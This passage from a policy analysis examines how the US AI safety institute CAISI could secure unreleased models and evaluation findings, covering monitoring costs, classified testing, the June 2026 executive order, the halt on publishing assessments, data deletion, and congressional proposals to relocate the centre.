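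Recruitment has been slow elsewhere too. The US Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to bring technical specialists into government, had taken on only 10 people by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The president told officials that month to expand its cyber hiring. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would pilot a scheme for CISA to borrow AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies.

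Despite these weaknesses, a small institute will usually do better with a mediocre host than with no monitoring. CAISI could hire one engineer, for about $200,000 a year, to tell the host's analysts which systems matter and write alerts for unusual use of a lab's key. That is about a tenth of what its own round-the-clock team would cost. But the engineer could not make up for missing analysts at the host's monitoring centre, and CAISI would probably not know they were missing.

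### Working inside security agencies

The NSA, GCHQ (the NCSC's parent agency) and the Energy Department's national laboratories already have guarded buildings, separate networks and cleared staff. An institute that works inside one of them saves the $400,000 a year that a secure room costs. It can also use knowledge that civilian testers lack, such as how a state would attack a network or what information would help someone design a nuclear weapon.

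Britain has kept its testers in a civilian department while building links to the security agencies. AISI has a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research arm and, according to Transformer, also works with the NCSC. In the US, Anthropic let the Energy Department's nuclear security agency test a Claude model in a top secret environment in 2024. CAISI's agreements with labs now support testing in classified environments, although NIST has not said where or how often this testing takes place.

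Classified testing, unlike testing on the developer's machines, needs an extra copy of the model, because a classified network normally has no connection to a lab's ordinary servers. The copy might sit on a government computer or in a commercial cloud built for secret work, but either way it is one more set of weights to guard. Security agencies are probably the government bodies best able to guard it, but a lab may still prefer to have no extra copy.

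An institute working as a guest also loses control over its timetable, because the agency has its own priorities for rooms and computers. If a finding becomes classified, testers without clearance cannot read it, and neither can most of the lab engineers who would have to fix the weakness.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The president's order on AI security gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the leading role in testing models' cyber capabilities. It does not mention CAISI. NIST's director must be consulted but does not run any of the main tasks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* divides those tasks as follows.

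| Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | 2 July |
| A classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director | No separate date |
| A voluntary framework for giving the government early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |

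Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The access must come with suitable protections for confidentiality, cyber security and intellectual property, and against insiders. The order does not define "suitable" or fund the protections, and all of its tasks depend on existing appropriations. If the agencies set demanding standards, a centre with $10 million might be unable to meet them on its own systems.

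The order may still leave CAISI with a large share of the work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's existing evaluations because of its technical expertise. Transformer described a report that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves CAISI's biological and chemical testing in place.

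If the NSA did the cyber tests and CAISI did the rest, CAISI would no longer need to hold some of the most dangerous cyber material. But two government bodies would then have access to the same unreleased model, and a lab would have to trust both. The order also doesn't specify which of them would have to tell the lab about a theft.

### CAISI's unpublished assessments

Within a week or so of the order, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Republican senator Ted Budd protested in a letter of 26 June to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials most involved with the centre. Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, whose headline linked the halt to growing national security concerns. Members of Congress were asking about the halt by August, and the Associated Press reported in November that publication had still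 not resumed. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

The ban seems to cover assessments but not everything CAISI produces, since it helped to publish a chemistry test and guidance on AI incidents in October. An account of an unfixed weakness in an American lab's model could help an attacker, so delaying it makes sense. But CAISI's last well-known assessment, in May, was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Withholding a report like that protects very little, because an attacker can examine the model directly.

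Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown American companies the risks of using Chinese models. He did not object to a larger role for the NSA, but he wanted it to work with CAISI, and CAISI to publish as much as possible. He also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. The order is less clear on this point. It lets the director decide which models are covered, but says only that agencies should share assessments "as appropriate".

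The halt makes it harder for CAISI to show Congress why it deserves $20 million a year. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*) that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

AISI's Mythos findings show that an institute can publish quickly without disclosing everything it knows. It can describe what a model could do and leave out the prompts and the unfixed weaknesses.

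### Collecting less and deleting sooner

The principles Hurel and colleagues recommend include data minimisation, which means collecting only what a task requires, and time-bound access, which ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Neither requires a new building or overnight staff.

The amount of material an institute holds equals the rate at which it arrives multiplied by how long the institute keeps it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 21 months after its first agreements, or roughly two a month. At two a month, it would eventually hold 72 sets of notes, transcripts and company documents if it kept each set for three years, but only six if it deleted each set after three months. The real figures would be lower, because some of the evaluations covered models that anyone can download.

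These numbers overstate how much deletion protects, since the newest material is usually the most valuable. A thief who got in during the week before a major release would find the current model's key and the latest weaknesses under either policy. Deletion helps more with material that stays sensitive for years, such as training methods and comparisons between labs.

Keys are easier to deal with. If a lab gives an institute two 30-day periods of access a year, a key that works only in those periods is useful to a thief for 60 days, or 16 per cent of the year. The lab can set the expiry date itself, so nobody at the institute has to remember to act. At present, evaluators may keep access indefinitely after they stop needing it because there is no standard procedure for withdrawing it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

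An institute can also avoid receiving documents. Its staff could read a lab's training report on the lab's own system, take notes on the points that affect the test and leave the report there. This would also reduce a legal difficulty. US federal agencies may destroy their records only under schedules approved by the National Archives, and British departments have duties under public records law. These rules would not apply to a report that never became a government record, though they would still apply to the staff's notes.

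Deleting too much harms the science, because testers need old results to see whether models are becoming more dangerous, and an outsider who doubts a finding needs the transcripts behind it. Investigators also need records after a breach. A reasonable compromise would be to keep scores and access logs for years, delete lab documents and detailed attack notes once the lab has fixed the weakness, and ask the lab to hold the full transcripts. That last step again relies on the lab, which might lose the transcripts or not want anyone to reread them.

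New York State has gone furthest in holding fewer secrets, though probably not by choice. In November 2026 its governor launched a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore has few lab secrets to lose, but it cannot warn anyone about a model before release. An institute set up to test unreleased models could not rely on public information alone.

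In the earlier example of a $200 million breach, it made sense to spend at most about $7.4 million a year on protection. An institute that halved the possible damage by holding fewer secrets would halve that limit to $3.7 million, which is still more than the full security operation would cost. There would still be a case for monitoring, but weak monitoring would be less dangerous.

### Proposals to move CAISI

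Members of Congress have discussed several options for moving CAISI. H.R. 9363 would commission a study of moving it to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST, keep it in Commerce and have it license and oversee the private bodies that audit labs. Two people familiar with discussions in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some members had also considered moving it to the Energy, War or State department.

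| Possible home | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in Commerce | More authority, and less exposure to NIST's budget | The same department still supplies much of the security |
| Energy Department | Cleared scientists, secure sites and large computers | Slower hiring |
| War Department | Military expertise and secure networks | The greatest strain on trust and openness |
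| State Department | Experience of international agreements | Little experience of testing technology |

One argument for leaving Commerce is that the department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a finding that a profitable model is unsafe. On security grounds, the Energy Department has the strongest claim, because it has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would give reviews to the NSA, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. If he is right, a government institute's main advantage over private testers is cleared access, which a security agency can provide more easily than NIST.

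Such a move would make hiring harder, which is the strongest practical argument against it. If all 40 of CAISI's staff needed a top secret clearance, stayed two years and waited eight months for it, about 13 of them would be waiting at any one time. Most foreign researchers would be ineligible. CAISI could reduce the delay by clearing only the people who do classified tests. For example, eight cleared staff could work at an Energy laboratory while the other 32 continued unclassified research at NIST.

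The effect on labs' trust is harder to predict. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so a lab reporting a weakness might wonder whether the agency would fix it or exploit it. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic might be reluctant to send its next model to a centre inside the War Department. But labs have already signed agreements that support classified testing, so they do not object to security agencies in principle. A licensing role could also make labs more cautious, even if CAISI stayed in Commerce, because companies tend to tell an adviser more than a regulator.

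The White House has been bringing CAISI closer without legislation. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October, according to CNA, and a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to transfer three of its senior staff. Supporters told the Associated Press that this could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please industry. The change would do less for security than a move to the Energy Department. The White House can give CAISI influence, but the centre would still need a laboratory, a monitoring team and somewhere to run its tests.

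If H.R. 9363 lapses in January, the study will lapse with it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier models and sees some bipartisan interest, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.
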